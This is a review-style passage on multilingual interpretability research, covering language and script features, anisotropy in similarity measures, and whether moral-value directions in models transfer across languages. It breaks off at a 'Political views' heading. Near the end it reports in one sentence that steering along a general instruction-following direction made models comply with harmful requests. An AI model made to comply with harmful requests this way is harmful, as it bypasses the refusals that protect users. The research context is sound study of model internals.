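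Some features that seem to represent a language may instead represent its script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its own script activates a largely different set of features (cited in Karne, 2026). But models are rarely trained on such text, so Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. In Gemma 3 27B, an average of 73% of the features active on either spelling of a sentence were active on both. For the same sentence in Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic, the figure was 50%. Script therefore seems to matter less than language when the model has been trained on plenty of text in both scripts.

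### Measuring the angle between languages

Related languages also have similar vectors. In all three models that Sterz and colleagues tested, Spanish and Portuguese were the closest pair. Marinov and colleagues studied such overlaps more systematically, using a different measure of angle.

The ordinary angle is partly arbitrary. As in the logit lens, a token's score is the product of the hidden state $\lambda$ and that token's vector $\gamma$. Suppose someone replaces every $\lambda$ with $A\lambda$ and every $\gamma$ with $(A^{-1})^{\top}\gamma$, for any invertible matrix $A$. Every score $\lambda^{\top}\gamma$ stays the same, so the model behaves exactly as before, but the angles between token vectors change. The covariance-adjusted inner product, also called the causal inner product, avoids this:

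$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \gamma',$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the token vectors over the whole vocabulary. It gives less weight to coordinates in which all tokens vary a lot. Take the vectors $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Their ordinary cosine is $(9-1)/10 = 0.8$, which looks like a close relationship. If the first coordinate has variance 9 across the vocabulary and the second has variance 1, with no correlation between them, the adjusted product is $9/9 - 1/1 = 0$. The two vectors looked similar only because of a coordinate in which large values are common.

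Marinov and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of eight languages, four Germanic (including English) and four Romance. For each pair, they averaged the differences between the vectors for words and their translations to get a direction, such as English to French. In Qwen3-4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, when two pairs had no language in common, their directions were mostly close to perpendicular.

The adjustment can produce angles close to 90 degrees, so Marinov and colleagues put more weight on the exceptions, which follow language families. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separates French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. The four Germanic languages form the corners of a rough tetrahedron, which is almost perpendicular to a direction for the Germanic family as a whole. Other overlaps come from spelling, such as those between directions involving German and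 a direction for capital letters, since German capitalises its nouns.

So languages are largely separable from one another, at least among eight European languages in the Latin alphabet. The study doesn't show that languages are separable from values. Its directions also come from the vectors of output words, so they are better evidence of how a model writes a language than of how its middle layers represent one. Adding the directions shifted the odds of the next word as expected but gave only limited control over longer text. Marinov and colleagues suggest that a safety filter built for English may carry over better to Spanish than to more distant languages. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

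### Reading a language and controlling it

A direction that identifies a language may not be the one that a model relies on to choose its output language. Srivastav tested this in a small Qwen model by finding, at each layer, the axis that best separated English sentences from Chinese ones. He then either pushed hidden states along this axis or deleted their position on it:

$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu) \cdot d\big)\, d,$$

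where $d$ is the axis and $\mu$ is the average hidden state.

The push at layer 18 made 99.4% of the characters in the answers to English prompts Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size. Removing the axis mostly failed to change the language. Without any intervention, 89% of the characters in the answers to Chinese prompts were Chinese, and removing the axis at an early or middle layer left this figure unchanged. Removing it at the last layer reduced the figure to 18%, and the model fell back on English. Steering at that layer also made the model repeat itself most often, so the drop may partly be due to general damage. Srivastav concludes that the model encodes language redundantly, so other directions can take over when one is missing.

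*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) finds these features in every layer. Martins and Dunn ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of the sentences in each language had representations closest to the average for their own language. A classifier trained to recognise about 200 languages had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) between 0.88 and 0.91 in every layer.

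This seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found few language-specific neurons in the middle layers. But layers only add to the hidden state, so information about the language could be added in the early layers and remain through the middle layers without dedicated neurons there. The results also don't refute shared concepts, as Martins and Dunn acknowledge. If a hidden state is $z_C + z_L$, the language should be readable wherever $z_L$ is present. Their evidence counts against the idea that middle layers discard the language, though only in one small model. A probe for values could therefore pick up on language at any layer.

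It is less clear than Srivastav suggests that his steering preserved meaning. He measured the language, repetitiveness and variety of the output, but not its accuracy. One prompt was a Chinese news sentence about the Nobel committee giving up on reaching Bob Dylan to tell him about his 2016 literature prize. Without steering, the model replied in Chinese, disputing the report but confirming that Dylan had won. When steered into English at layer 18, it wrote that Dylan had never received the prize. Perhaps the axis encodes more than language, or perhaps this small model is less reliable about Dylan in English. Giving the model the same sentence in English, without steering, would help distinguish these explanations.

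### When everything looks similar

Comparisons between hidden states face a further problem, called anisotropy. Hidden states tend to crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, so even unrelated ones have a high cosine. Suppose that two hidden states are $m + x$ and $m + x'$, where $m$ is common to all texts and $x$ and $x'$ are specific to each. If the three are at right angles to one another and $x$ and $x'$ have the same length, then

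$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert m \rVert^2}{\lVert m \rVert^2 + \lVert x \rVert^2}.$$

If $m$ is ten times as long as $x$, the cosine is 0.99, even though the texts have nothing specific in common. Subtracting $m$ reduces the cosine to 0.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found average cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.99 between random hidden states. They tested 21 models from five families, using four measures of how much a model's languages share. They also trained each model on five tasks in English and tested it in other languages to see whether the measures predicted anything useful.

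| Measure | What it compares | Rank correlation with transfer | Holds within model families? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | whether sentences that are similar in one language are also similar in another | 0.14 | no |
| Gaussian mixture dominance | how many tokens fit another language's cluster better than their own | 0.52 | no |
| Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) | whether each neuron responds alike to translations | 0.84 | no |
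| Interlingual local overlap (ILO) | how many of a token's nearest neighbours are in other languages | 0.90 | yes |

CKA gave nearly the same score to every model, which Holmström and colleagues attribute to the shared direction of the cone. The mixture method failed because it discarded the directions that distinguish the languages, which made the languages appear to have merged. It first keeps only the directions that account for 98% of the variation in the hidden states. In every model with a high score, two directions were enough. A probe restricted to those two directions identified the language no better than chance, but a probe on the discarded ones was 96 to 99% accurate. The method also gave XGLM, a multilingual model that transfers well, the same near-zero score as OPT, a mostly English model.

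Local overlap was the only measure linked to transfer within model families as well as between them. It predicts transfer on tasks such as reading comprehension, so the link doesn't show that it measures shared values. The ten languages compared were also all fairly well resourced.

### Similar features that cannot be swapped

Even a trustworthy measure of similarity doesn't show whether a model can use one language's representation in place of another's. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. They trained two kinds on five models, using maths problems that each model could solve in all six test languages.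 One kind was ordinary, and the other, GI-SAE, was also trained to produce similar features for the same problem in every language.

They then ran a model on, say, its French solution to a problem. Wherever a feature was active in both the French and the Chinese solution, they replaced its French strength with the Chinese one and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. If the features are interchangeable, the predictions should change little. As a control, they took the replacement strengths from a different problem or shuffled them, and this changed the predictions more in 25 of 28 comparisons.

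GI-SAE made the languages look more alike, as measured by CKA, at nearly every layer of every model. The models were unchanged, so the higher similarity came from GI-SAE. Disruption per swapped feature fell consistently only in the two Qwen models, at all 25 layers tested. It fell at only 7 of 17 layers in Llama, where similarity rose the most, and increased at all 16 layers in Gemma. CKA performed poorly in the comparison by Holmström and colleagues, which may partly explain why higher similarity didn't reliably come with less disruption.

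The gap appears in Gemma even without GI-SAE. At layer 15, its languages shared 96.5% of their active features, but swapping the feature strengths changed the most likely next token in 63% of cases. This doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma reasons differently in French and Chinese. The strength of a shared feature could also carry information about the language, and Bogdanov and Huang checked only the token after the reasoning, not whether the final answer changed. They also tested only maths, on models with at most 4 billion parameters.

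A related result concerns sentiment, which is closer to values. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found high cosine similarity between sentiment directions derived from one language and those derived from several, but its method selected different layers and neurons for steering with each. The paper presents this as proof of distinct pathways in the model. That seems too strong, because a small difference between two directions could be enough to change which layers and neurons are selected.

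Feature labels can mislead too. Researchers usually have a language model name each feature from the texts that activate it most. Karne selected features whose labels described content and which responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features failed to respond to the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in an English paraphrase. A feature labelled "deception" might therefore miss deception in Serbian, and users couldn't tell this from the label. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) add in *Multilingual Steering by Design* that most sparse autoencoders are trained only on English text.

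### What a study of values must control for

To compare the English and Chinese fairness directions, a researcher should use equal numbers of fair and unfair acts in each language and take the difference between the fair and unfair means within each. If most of the unfair examples were Chinese, a probe could score well by detecting Chinese instead of unfairness. Subtracting within a language also removes the common part $m$, which would otherwise inflate the cosine. The researcher should still compare the result with unrelated directions from the same layer, and a match between French and Spanish would be little evidence about Chinese.

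This subtraction also removes any offset that Chinese adds to the fairness score, so the researcher has to measure that offset separately. One way is to take morally neutral texts, such as weather reports, in both languages and subtract the average English hidden state from the average Chinese one. If the difference has a clearly larger component along the fairness direction than along random directions, then Chinese shifts the score even for texts with no moral content.

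Neither measurement shows that the model uses the direction. To test that, the researcher could replace the fairness component in the Chinese run with the one from the English run of the same story, then check whether the verdict or the language of the answer changes. As controls, the researcher could use components from a different English story and from a second Chinese telling of the same story. Any experiment that steers the language also needs to compare the steered answer with the model's unsteered answer to a translated prompt. Without that comparison, the researcher can't tell whether a changed verdict came from the new language or from the steering itself, which may have caused the loss of Dylan's Nobel Prize.

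## Do different languages share the same internal directions for moral concepts?

In 2024, Xu and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of value directions across languages, covering seven concepts, 16 languages and nine models from three families. For each concept and language, they tested how well the direction worked, how closely it matched the directions from other languages, and whether another language's direction would work equally well in its place.

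### What the directions are directions for

The seven concepts are commonsense morality, deontology (the ethics of duties), utilitarianism (the ethics of well-being), fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. Each comes from an existing English dataset of contrasting texts, and a direction can capture only the differences between those texts. One commonsense morality example contrasts exposing the truth about an employee who spread fake news with covering it up. The utilitarianism dataset contrasts more and less pleasant events, such as getting free milkshakes and buying a giant cream cheese shake. The fairness dataset contrasts sentences that defy a stereotype with sentences that fit one, such as a mother doing yardwork and a mother cooking. A fairness direction based on these sentences might be of little use for finding out whether a model treats a paternity ultimatum as fair.

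Xu and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the datasets into 15 more languages, from French and Chinese to Swahili and Chichewa. For each language and layer, they computed the difference of means using the hidden state of each text's last token, then tested it on held-out pairs. Guessing which text in a pair has the property would be right 50% of the time. They report the result from the best layer.

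### Recognition follows the training data

Averaged over the seven concepts, recognition accuracy exceeded 65% for every model in every language known to be in its training data. The lowest average was for the smallest BLOOMZ model in Chichewa, which makes up 0.00007% of its training data. Harmfulness, toxicity, commonsense morality and deontology were easier to recognise than truthfulness, fairness and utilitarianism.

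The role of training data is clearest in a comparison of two languages. The training data of Llama 2 includes a little Finnish but no Swahili, according to the published figures, while that of BLOOMZ includes a little Swahili but no Finnish. These are the accuracies of the two models with about 7 billion parameters, in percent:

| Concept | Model | English | Spanish | Finnish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
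| Deontology | Llama 2 | 97.5 | 91.7 | 83.4 | 69.1 |
| Deontology | BLOOMZ | 91.5 | 92.0 | 64.1 | 81.4 |
| Fairness | Llama 2 | 78.3 | 72.1 | 68.0 | 57.8 |
| Fairness | BLOOMZ | 75.9 | 74.8 | 57.2 | 70.0 |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 2 | 77.3 | 74.0 | 68.8 | 55.3 |
| Utilitarianism | BLOOMZ | 76.9 | 74.7 | 55.1 | 66.4 |

Llama 2 does worse in Swahili than in Finnish for all three concepts, while the other model does better in Swahili. Both models received the same translations, so bad Swahili translations can't explain Llama 2's weaker Swahili results.

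The near-perfect scores for harmfulness deserve less weight. Llama 2 7B scored 94.2% for harmfulness in Chichewa, a language not in its listed training data, but only 53.6% for utilitarianism. One sample pair contrasts a question about customer segments with a command to write a hacking script. A direction could separate such texts partly by their form, which survives translation even into a language the model handles poorly.

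### How closely the directions match

The directions for moral concepts were most similar across languages in the middle layers, much like those for words such as "book" and "lemon". Larger models recognised the moral concepts better, but the similarity across languages did not increase steadily with model size.

As a baseline for the cosines, Xu and colleagues compared directions for different concepts. These are the averages for the 7-billion-parameter models:

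| Model | Same concept, English and French | Different concepts, both English | Different concepts, English and French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Directions for different concepts are far from perpendicular, even within English. Every pair contrasts something good with something bad, so all seven directions may share a general component for goodness, or just for pleasant language. The French and English directions may have only this component in common.

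The table allows a rough check. Suppose that each English direction $v_c$ has length 1 and is the sum of a general part $g$ and a part $s_c$ specific to the concept, and that these parts are all at right angles to one another. Write the French parts as $g'$ and $s'_c$. Two different concepts then overlap only through the general parts, so in Llama 2

$$g \cdot g' = 0.54, \qquad g \cdot g' + s_c \cdot s'_c = 0.95, \qquad s_c \cdot s'_c = 0.41.$$

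Within English, the general part accounts for 0.56 of the squared length, which leaves 0.44 for the specific part. If the French specific part is equally long, the cosine between the two specific parts is $0.41/0.44 \approx 0.93$. The same calculation gives 0.94 for Qwen and 0.82 for BLOOMZ. The English and French directions therefore share much more than a general component for good and bad. But each concept has its own dataset, so the specific part may include quirks of that dataset as well as the concept.

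The general part could well be emotional tone, which also carries over between languages. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* reports cosines between single-language and pooled sentiment directions ranging from 0.937, for Javanese in Qwen 3, to 0.997 in Gemma 3. Each pool includes the language being compared, which raises the cosine, but the match for Javanese is still close.

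### Three irregularities

French is a favourable case because it is one of the best-represented languages after English in the training data of both Llama 2 and BLOOMZ. Across all the languages, Xu and colleagues found three ways in which the directions were not uniformly shared.

In Llama 2 7B, the directions from languages other than English resemble one another more than they resemble the English ones, though the English and French directions are still close, with a cosine of 0.95. BLOOMZ shows no such gap around English. Its outliers are Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, the four languages with the least training data. The Spanish directions also match the others poorly, although Spanish makes up 10.85% of the data, and Xu and colleagues do not explain why.

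Similarity also follows language families once the amount of training data is taken into account. In BLOOMZ, Tamil and Telugu match most languages poorly but match each other well, and so do Swahili and Chichewa. Xu and colleagues correlated the similarity of directions with how closely the languages are related. Over all pairs in Llama 2 7B, the correlation was −0.04. English obscures the pattern because its directions differ from those of every other language, including its relatives French and Spanish. When they computed separate correlations for pairs with and without English and averaged the two, the result was 0.77. With 12 languages, the English group contains only 11 pairs, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the correlation also rose in the other models, to 0.36 in BLOOMZ 7B and 0.39 in Qwen 7B. Similar grammar had a comparable effect. Related languages also share many words and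 word pieces, so more similar directions don't necessarily mean more similar moral concepts.

Directions also transfer unevenly between languages. Xu and colleagues count a transfer as successful when a direction from one language works at least as well in a second language as the second language's own direction. In Llama 2 and Qwen, directions transfer mainly from high-resource to low-resource languages. Xu and colleagues also compared eight languages, including English, that were in the training data of both Llama 2 and BLOOMZ. In the largest BLOOMZ, directions from all seven other languages worked at least as well on English text as the English directions, while in Llama 2 none did at any model size.

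Part of this asymmetry may come from the standard, since a language whose own direction is poor is easy to match. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that accuracy alone doesn't decide whether a direction transfers. In Llama 2 7B, transfer failed in 45% of cases even when the source language had the higher accuracy, but it failed in 94% when the source had the lower accuracy, so accuracy matters a great deal. In BLOOMZ, the failure rates were 32% and 67%.

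A transfer also counts as a failure even if it comes close, for example when a borrowed direction gets 97.0% and the language's own direction gets 97.5%. One-way transfer could therefore occur because the languages share a single direction and English gives the best estimate of it. The same may be true in the steering experiments by Schut and colleagues.

### Is the training mix the cause?

Llama 2's training data is mostly English, and none of the other languages studied makes up more than 0.16% of it. BLOOMZ's training data is 30% English, 16% Chinese, 13% French and 11% Spanish. Xu and colleagues conclude that the imbalance causes the irregularities. They cautiously advise developers not to let one language dominate the training data and to include more text in the least represented languages.

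The reversal of Finnish and Swahili between Llama 2 and BLOOMZ is good evidence that the mix of training languages affects how well a model recognizes moral concepts in each language. The evidence that the mix affects how similar the directions are across languages is weaker, because the two models differ in other ways. For instance, Llama 2's chat versions also had preference training.

Results from the three BLOOMZ models suggest that the mix of languages in the training data doesn't alone determine how well directions transfer. The models share the same mix but differ in size. In the smallest, directions from only one of seven other languages worked as well on English as English's own. In the middle one, directions from six did, and in the largest, directions from all seven did. Perhaps a balanced mix makes shared directions possible and a model also needs enough capacity to form them.

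In a controlled experiment on general features, Harrasse and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on different mixes of languages. The middle layers shared the most features across languages, whatever the proportion of English. If values behave the same way, a dominant language needn't prevent sharing, though it may still affect how accurately each language connects to the shared features. Nobody can infer this from Qwen because its developers did not publish its language mix. Xu and colleagues had to guess which other languages it was trained on from how well it recognised the concepts in them.

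### How moral concepts are arranged within English

Two studies from 2026 examine in more detail how moral concepts are arranged, but only with English text. Both draw on Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral judgments rest on several basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations, along with scenarios that break an ordinary social convention. For each foundation, they took the difference between the model's average internal activations on the two kinds of scenario as a direction, then tested that direction on Reddit posts that people had labelled. All five directions picked out the right posts in all seven models that had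 only been trained to predict text. Later training strengthened some foundations and weakened others, but it did not create them.

But the effect on real posts was modest. Even at the best layer, the posts for a foundation lay only 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations from the baseline. If the scores follow a bell curve, a post about care would outscore a baseline post 55% to 69% of the time. Yu and colleagues say it remains unclear how these structures carry over to other languages.

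*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* covers six moral foundations in three OLMo models. Its probes were nearly perfect, but their task was easier because they only had to distinguish short generated sentences from matched neutral ones. The six directions stay distinct, and the component they share forms within the first few thousand steps of training. The study leaves open whether this component represents morality or just emotional charge. Yu and colleagues offer some evidence that it isn't purely emotional, since their moral scenarios did not score uniformly more negative than their conventional ones on a word-based measure of sentiment.

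The OLMo study also looked at dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for care and authority together account for only about 12% of such a dilemma's direction (measured by squared length), compared with about 4% for foundations that play no part in it. This limits what we can conclude from the 2024 results, because a model could use the same direction for each individual concept in English and Chinese and still represent the conflict between the parents' money and the girlfriend's dignity differently in the two languages.

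### The objection from translated data

All the non-English texts in the 2024 study are translations of English ones, so the directions might match because Google Translate reproduced the same English concept in 15 other languages.

Xu and colleagues recognise this as their main limitation. They say that their conclusions rest on patterns across many concepts, languages and models, and that similar translation errors in every language should leave those patterns intact. They add that translations tend to resemble their source, which should make English look closer to the other languages, yet English still stands apart in Llama 2.

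The noise is unlikely to be similar in every language, since Google Translate probably handles French much better than Chichewa. Only the English text is original. The other 15 versions come from the same translation system, which could make them more similar to one another than to English. A stronger defence is that BLOOMZ was given the same texts and shows no gap between English and the other languages, so the translations can't be the main reason for the gap in Llama 2.

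More recent work suggests that good translation preserves most moral cues. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude Sonnet to translate about 50,000 English social media posts, labelled for five moral foundations, into Polish. He then trained classifiers on both versions and measured how often they ranked a post with a given foundation above one without it. For care in Reddit posts, the figures were 85.0% in English and 84.3% in Polish. Most gaps were between one and two percentage points. Some translations changed the tone. For example, a neutral English question about sleeping with someone became crude in Polish.

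The gap was largest for authority. Skórski attributes this to a cultural difference in how Polish speakers express authority, but his data can't show that. The posts were translated from English and kept their original labels, so no Polish speaker wrote them or judged their moral content. He acknowledges that measuring such differences would require native speakers to relabel the posts.

The same gap affects the other part of Xu and colleagues' reply, about culture. They say they study how models represent values in several languages, not how cultures differ, and suggest that their method could also reveal such differences. The mistakes an English direction makes in another language may show where values diverge. But because the labels are inherited, "correct" means "as judged in English". If Chinese speakers would judge an act differently, a direction that captured their view would be marked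 wrong, while imposing the English view would count as successful transfer.

The OLMo study suggests that the choice of texts matters a great deal. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* also derived directions for the same six foundations from a separate set of English scenarios written by psychologists. The cosines between the two directions for each foundation were 0.07 to 0.21, which is higher than chance but far below the 0.95 between directions from an English dataset and its French translation. The two comparisons used different models, and the second set of scenarios had only five per foundation, so random error must account for some of the mismatch. Still, a direction may depend more on which examples of unfairness the researchers chose than on whether the examples were in English or French. The high cosines in the 2024 study show that a model represents a text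 and its translation in much the same way, but not that texts about fairness written independently by Chinese and English speakers would produce the same direction.

Researchers can reduce the dependence on English by starting from another language. For a 2026 study of Chinese social values, a different team, also Xu and colleagues, based dilemmas on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily* and had a model write them in Chinese. They had the texts translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Arabic, and language students checked the translations. In Qwen3-8B, hidden states for the option that upholds a value form a separate cluster from those for the option that sacrifices it, more clearly in some layers than in others. This shows that such contrasts don't depend on English sources. But a direction shared across these translations could be a Chinese concept carried into English.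 To rule out carryover from either source language, researchers need texts written and judged by native speakers of each language. They could then compare the direction from stories written by native Chinese speakers with the one from English stories translated into Chinese.

### Recognition without endorsement

Every score in the 2024 comparison measures whether a model recognizes a moral distinction, not which action it would favor. For example, a model may distinguish exposing the fake news from covering it up in both Finnish and English, regardless of which it would recommend.

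Models' behaviour suggests that they can recognise the same moral concepts in different languages and still reach different verdicts. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 models in six languages, using moral judgments from English sources, Chinese sources or native speakers of each language. Changing the language changed the models' verdicts, but it did not make them reason with concepts more typical of that language's speakers. The models generally matched people's judgments best in English, even when those judgments came from Chinese speakers. This is roughly what we would expect if the languages shared a set of moral concepts that the models could apply most reliably in English, though verdicts alone can't confirm it.

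An offset between languages could also explain the different verdicts. The OLMo study found a comparable shift within English when it applied directions derived from plain statements to stories about dilemmas. The directions still ranked the moral text above the neutral one in more than 90% of pairs, but with the cut-off that had worked for plain statements, the probes for authority and loyalty did little better than chance. If a change of style can shift the scores that much, a change from English to Chinese might too.

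## Does steering toward a value learned in one language work in others?

A probe can find the same fairness direction in English and Chinese even if no later layer uses it. Steering tests whether the model does use it. Suppose a researcher takes the fairness direction found in Chinese text and adds it to the model's activations while the model answers in Spanish. If the model then picks fairer options, the later layers must respond to that direction in Spanish too.

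A direction that detects a value well can be less effective for changing it. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish answers that express a value from answers that don't. The probes were accurate, with an F1 score of about 0.95, but steering along their directions had about a third less effect than steering along the difference of means.

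A clean test would take a vector from texts in one language and apply it unchanged to questions written independently in another. The controls would include random vectors of the same length and vectors for other values. If a fairness vector raises patriotism as much as fairness, it isn't specific to fairness. The answers should also stay fluent and in the right language, since a model that is breaking down may choose different answers for reasons unrelated to values. None of the studies below meets all of these conditions.

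### Twelve Chinese values in six languages

The 2026 study by Xu and colleagues covers the twelve values that the Chinese government promotes as core socialist values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. For each one, the researchers chose conflicting values, partly using Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges values in a circle with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite.

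A DeepSeek model then wrote 1,600 dilemmas per value, each with one option that upholds the value and one that sacrifices it. Two graduate students reviewed all 19,200 and kept the 14,400 that both approved. Including translations into five languages, the dataset, C-Voices, contains 86,400 dilemmas. In one, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to allow resorts that would bring growth but harm wildlife. The option that upholds "freedom" is to allow them, on the grounds that local governments should choose their own path.

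Xu and colleagues used 12,000 dilemmas to find the vectors and the other 2,400 to test them. They steered only the half of the layers where the average hidden states for the two kinds of option were farthest apart. They also skipped any hidden state whose cosine similarity with the value vector was 0.1 or less, so that steering would not affect unrelated text.

In an experiment on Qwen3-8B, the effect of steering depended on the choice of layers. Steering the selected layers raised the score by 1.6 points, while steering the same number of random layers raised it by 0.5. Steering every layer lowered the score by 5.0 points and nearly halved the variety of word pairs in the output. Steering the selected layers reduced accuracy on three parts of the MMLU exam by at most half a point.

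For the main score, the model sees a dilemma and the option that upholds the value, and rates from 0 to 4 how closely the option resembles its own choice. These are the average scores, apparently rescaled to a maximum of 100, with the gain from steering in brackets:

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 (+5.6) | 93.7 (+3.2) | 90.2 (+6.0) | 89.6 (+6.7) |
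| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 (+2.4) | 89.0 (+1.8) | 91.8 (+0.3) | 87.3 (+0.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 (+4.5) | 88.5 (+4.1) | 87.0 (+5.5) | 81.7 (+18.1) |
| Mistral 7B | 63.55 (+19.9) | 88.06 (+3.5) | 79.6 (+10.2) | 91.4 (+1.8) |

Without steering, Mistral's support for these values was by far the lowest in Chinese. In the governor's dilemma, for example, it rated the option to build the resorts 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian. Its explanation in Chinese was that growth should not harm the environment, while its explanation in Russian emphasized the freedom to decide and economic development.

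Steering raised the score in all 16 combinations of model and language, by an average of 5.87 points. Two combinations, Mistral in Chinese and Llama in Russian, account for 40% of the total gain, and the other 14 average 4.0 points. The Llama figure may be unreliable, because in the same column a rival method based on sparse autoencoders gains 24.7 points from a starting score of 81.7, which would put it above 106.

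In a separate experiment on transfer, Xu and colleagues took vectors from the Chinese dilemmas only and applied them to test sets in five other languages, including French and Vietnamese versions they had translated for this purpose. Scores rose in all five. They cautiously conclude that the languages partly share their representations of these values. The test dilemmas had not been used to make the vectors, but the same model had written both sets from the same instructions, so the two sets had much in common besides the values.

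The results for individual values again show that a direction can separate the two kinds of option well without steering the model well. The freedom direction was among the best at separating them, and the rule of law direction was among the worst. Yet steering towards the rule of law made Qwen3-8B choose the matching option more often, by 8 points in English and 29 in Japanese. Steering towards freedom added about 4 to 6 points in English, Japanese and Russian but nothing in Chinese, even though the model's support for freedom started lowest in Chinese.

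### Different starting points, similar pushes

Xu and colleagues note that the gains from steering are more stable across languages than the unsteered scores are. An offset between languages could explain this. Suppose that a model's score in language $L$ is

$$\text{score}_L = 100\,\sigma(s + o_L + \delta),$$

where $s$ is the position of an option along a shared value direction, $o_L$ is the offset of the language, $\delta$ is the effect of steering, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, as in a probe. The offsets make the unsteered scores differ, but $\delta$ is the same in every language.

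What is stable in the table is that the gains are all positive. Their size varies a lot, from 1.8 points for Mistral in Russian to 19.9 in Chinese. Part of the reason must be the limited scale, since a score of 91 can't rise by 20 points. The formula allows a rough check of how much this explains. Mistral's gain in Chinese implies a $\delta$ of about 1.06. If steering had the same effect in the other languages, these gains would follow:

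| Language | Unsteered score | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 79.6 | 12.3 | 10.2 |
| English | 88.1 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Russian | 91.4 | 5.5 | 1.8 |

Assuming the same push in every language predicts the order of the gains correctly and comes close to the actual gain in Japanese, but it predicts twice the actual gain in English and three times the actual gain in Russian. The calculation treats an average over many dilemmas as a single dilemma, so it is inconclusive, but it suggests that the effect's direction is more consistent across Mistral's languages than its strength.

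The scale's limited range also makes it hard to tell whether steering reduces disagreement between languages. The gap between Mistral's highest and lowest scores shrank from 28 points to 10, but it would have shrunk even if steering had affected every language equally, because the high scores had little room to rise.

### Vectors from a model's own answers

The vectors in C-Voices come from answer options in the model's input. Han and colleagues took theirs from the model's output, which is closer to its own preferences. They gave models 26,334 real user questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer expressed a given value, such as benevolence or power. They subtracted the mean activation for answers that didn't express the value from the mean for answers that did, and called the result the value's intrinsic vector. They then repeated the procedure with an instruction to prioritise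 the value to get a prompted vector.

All the vectors came from English. To test them, Han and colleagues used a standard questionnaire for Schwartz's ten values in five languages. The models answered either on its six-point scale or in free text, which GPT-4o rated from 0 to 10. These are the average changes for the intrinsic vectors:

| Model and steering strength | Format | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
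|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | six-point scale | +1.86 | +1.37 | +2.13 | +2.05 | +1.29 |
| | free text | +1.03 | +0.85 | +1.01 | +1.06 | +0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2 | six-point scale | +1.22 | +1.20 | +1.14 | +1.52 | +0.44 |
| | free text | +0.29 | +0.34 | +0.91 | +1.06 | +0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4 | six-point scale | +1.54 | −0.29 | +0.91 | +1.91 | −0.59 |
| | free text | +0.63 | +0.35 | +1.28 | +1.58 | +0.48 |
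| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2 | six-point scale | +0.80 | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.04 | −1.61 |
| | free text | +0.45 | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.34 | +0.20 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the English vectors worked in every language, and in Spanish and French they worked about as well as in English or better. In the smallest model, they helped little or not at all outside English, which fits the earlier signs that larger models share more between languages.

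In Llama, doubling the steering strength increased the effect in English but reversed it in Chinese and Korean on the six-point scale. In free text, the effect stayed positive in both languages. If the vector had represented a different value in Korean, the effect should have reversed in free text too. More likely, the stronger steering disrupted how the model used the answer scale in those languages. A developer who tuned the strength on an English questionnaire would have chosen the higher setting and missed the problem.

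Prompted vectors had a larger average effect than intrinsic ones in Qwen2.5-7B, 2.21 points versus 1.74 on the six-point scale. But part of what they add is not specific to any one value. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each of ten values and found that the differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48. Steering a model along the average of these differences made it follow instructions more readily, including instructions to comply with harmful requests. After the researchers removed the part each prompted vector shared with its intrinsic counterpart, the remainder still raised value scores in all five languages. Some of the transfer may therefore come from a general tendency to follow instructions.

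### Political views

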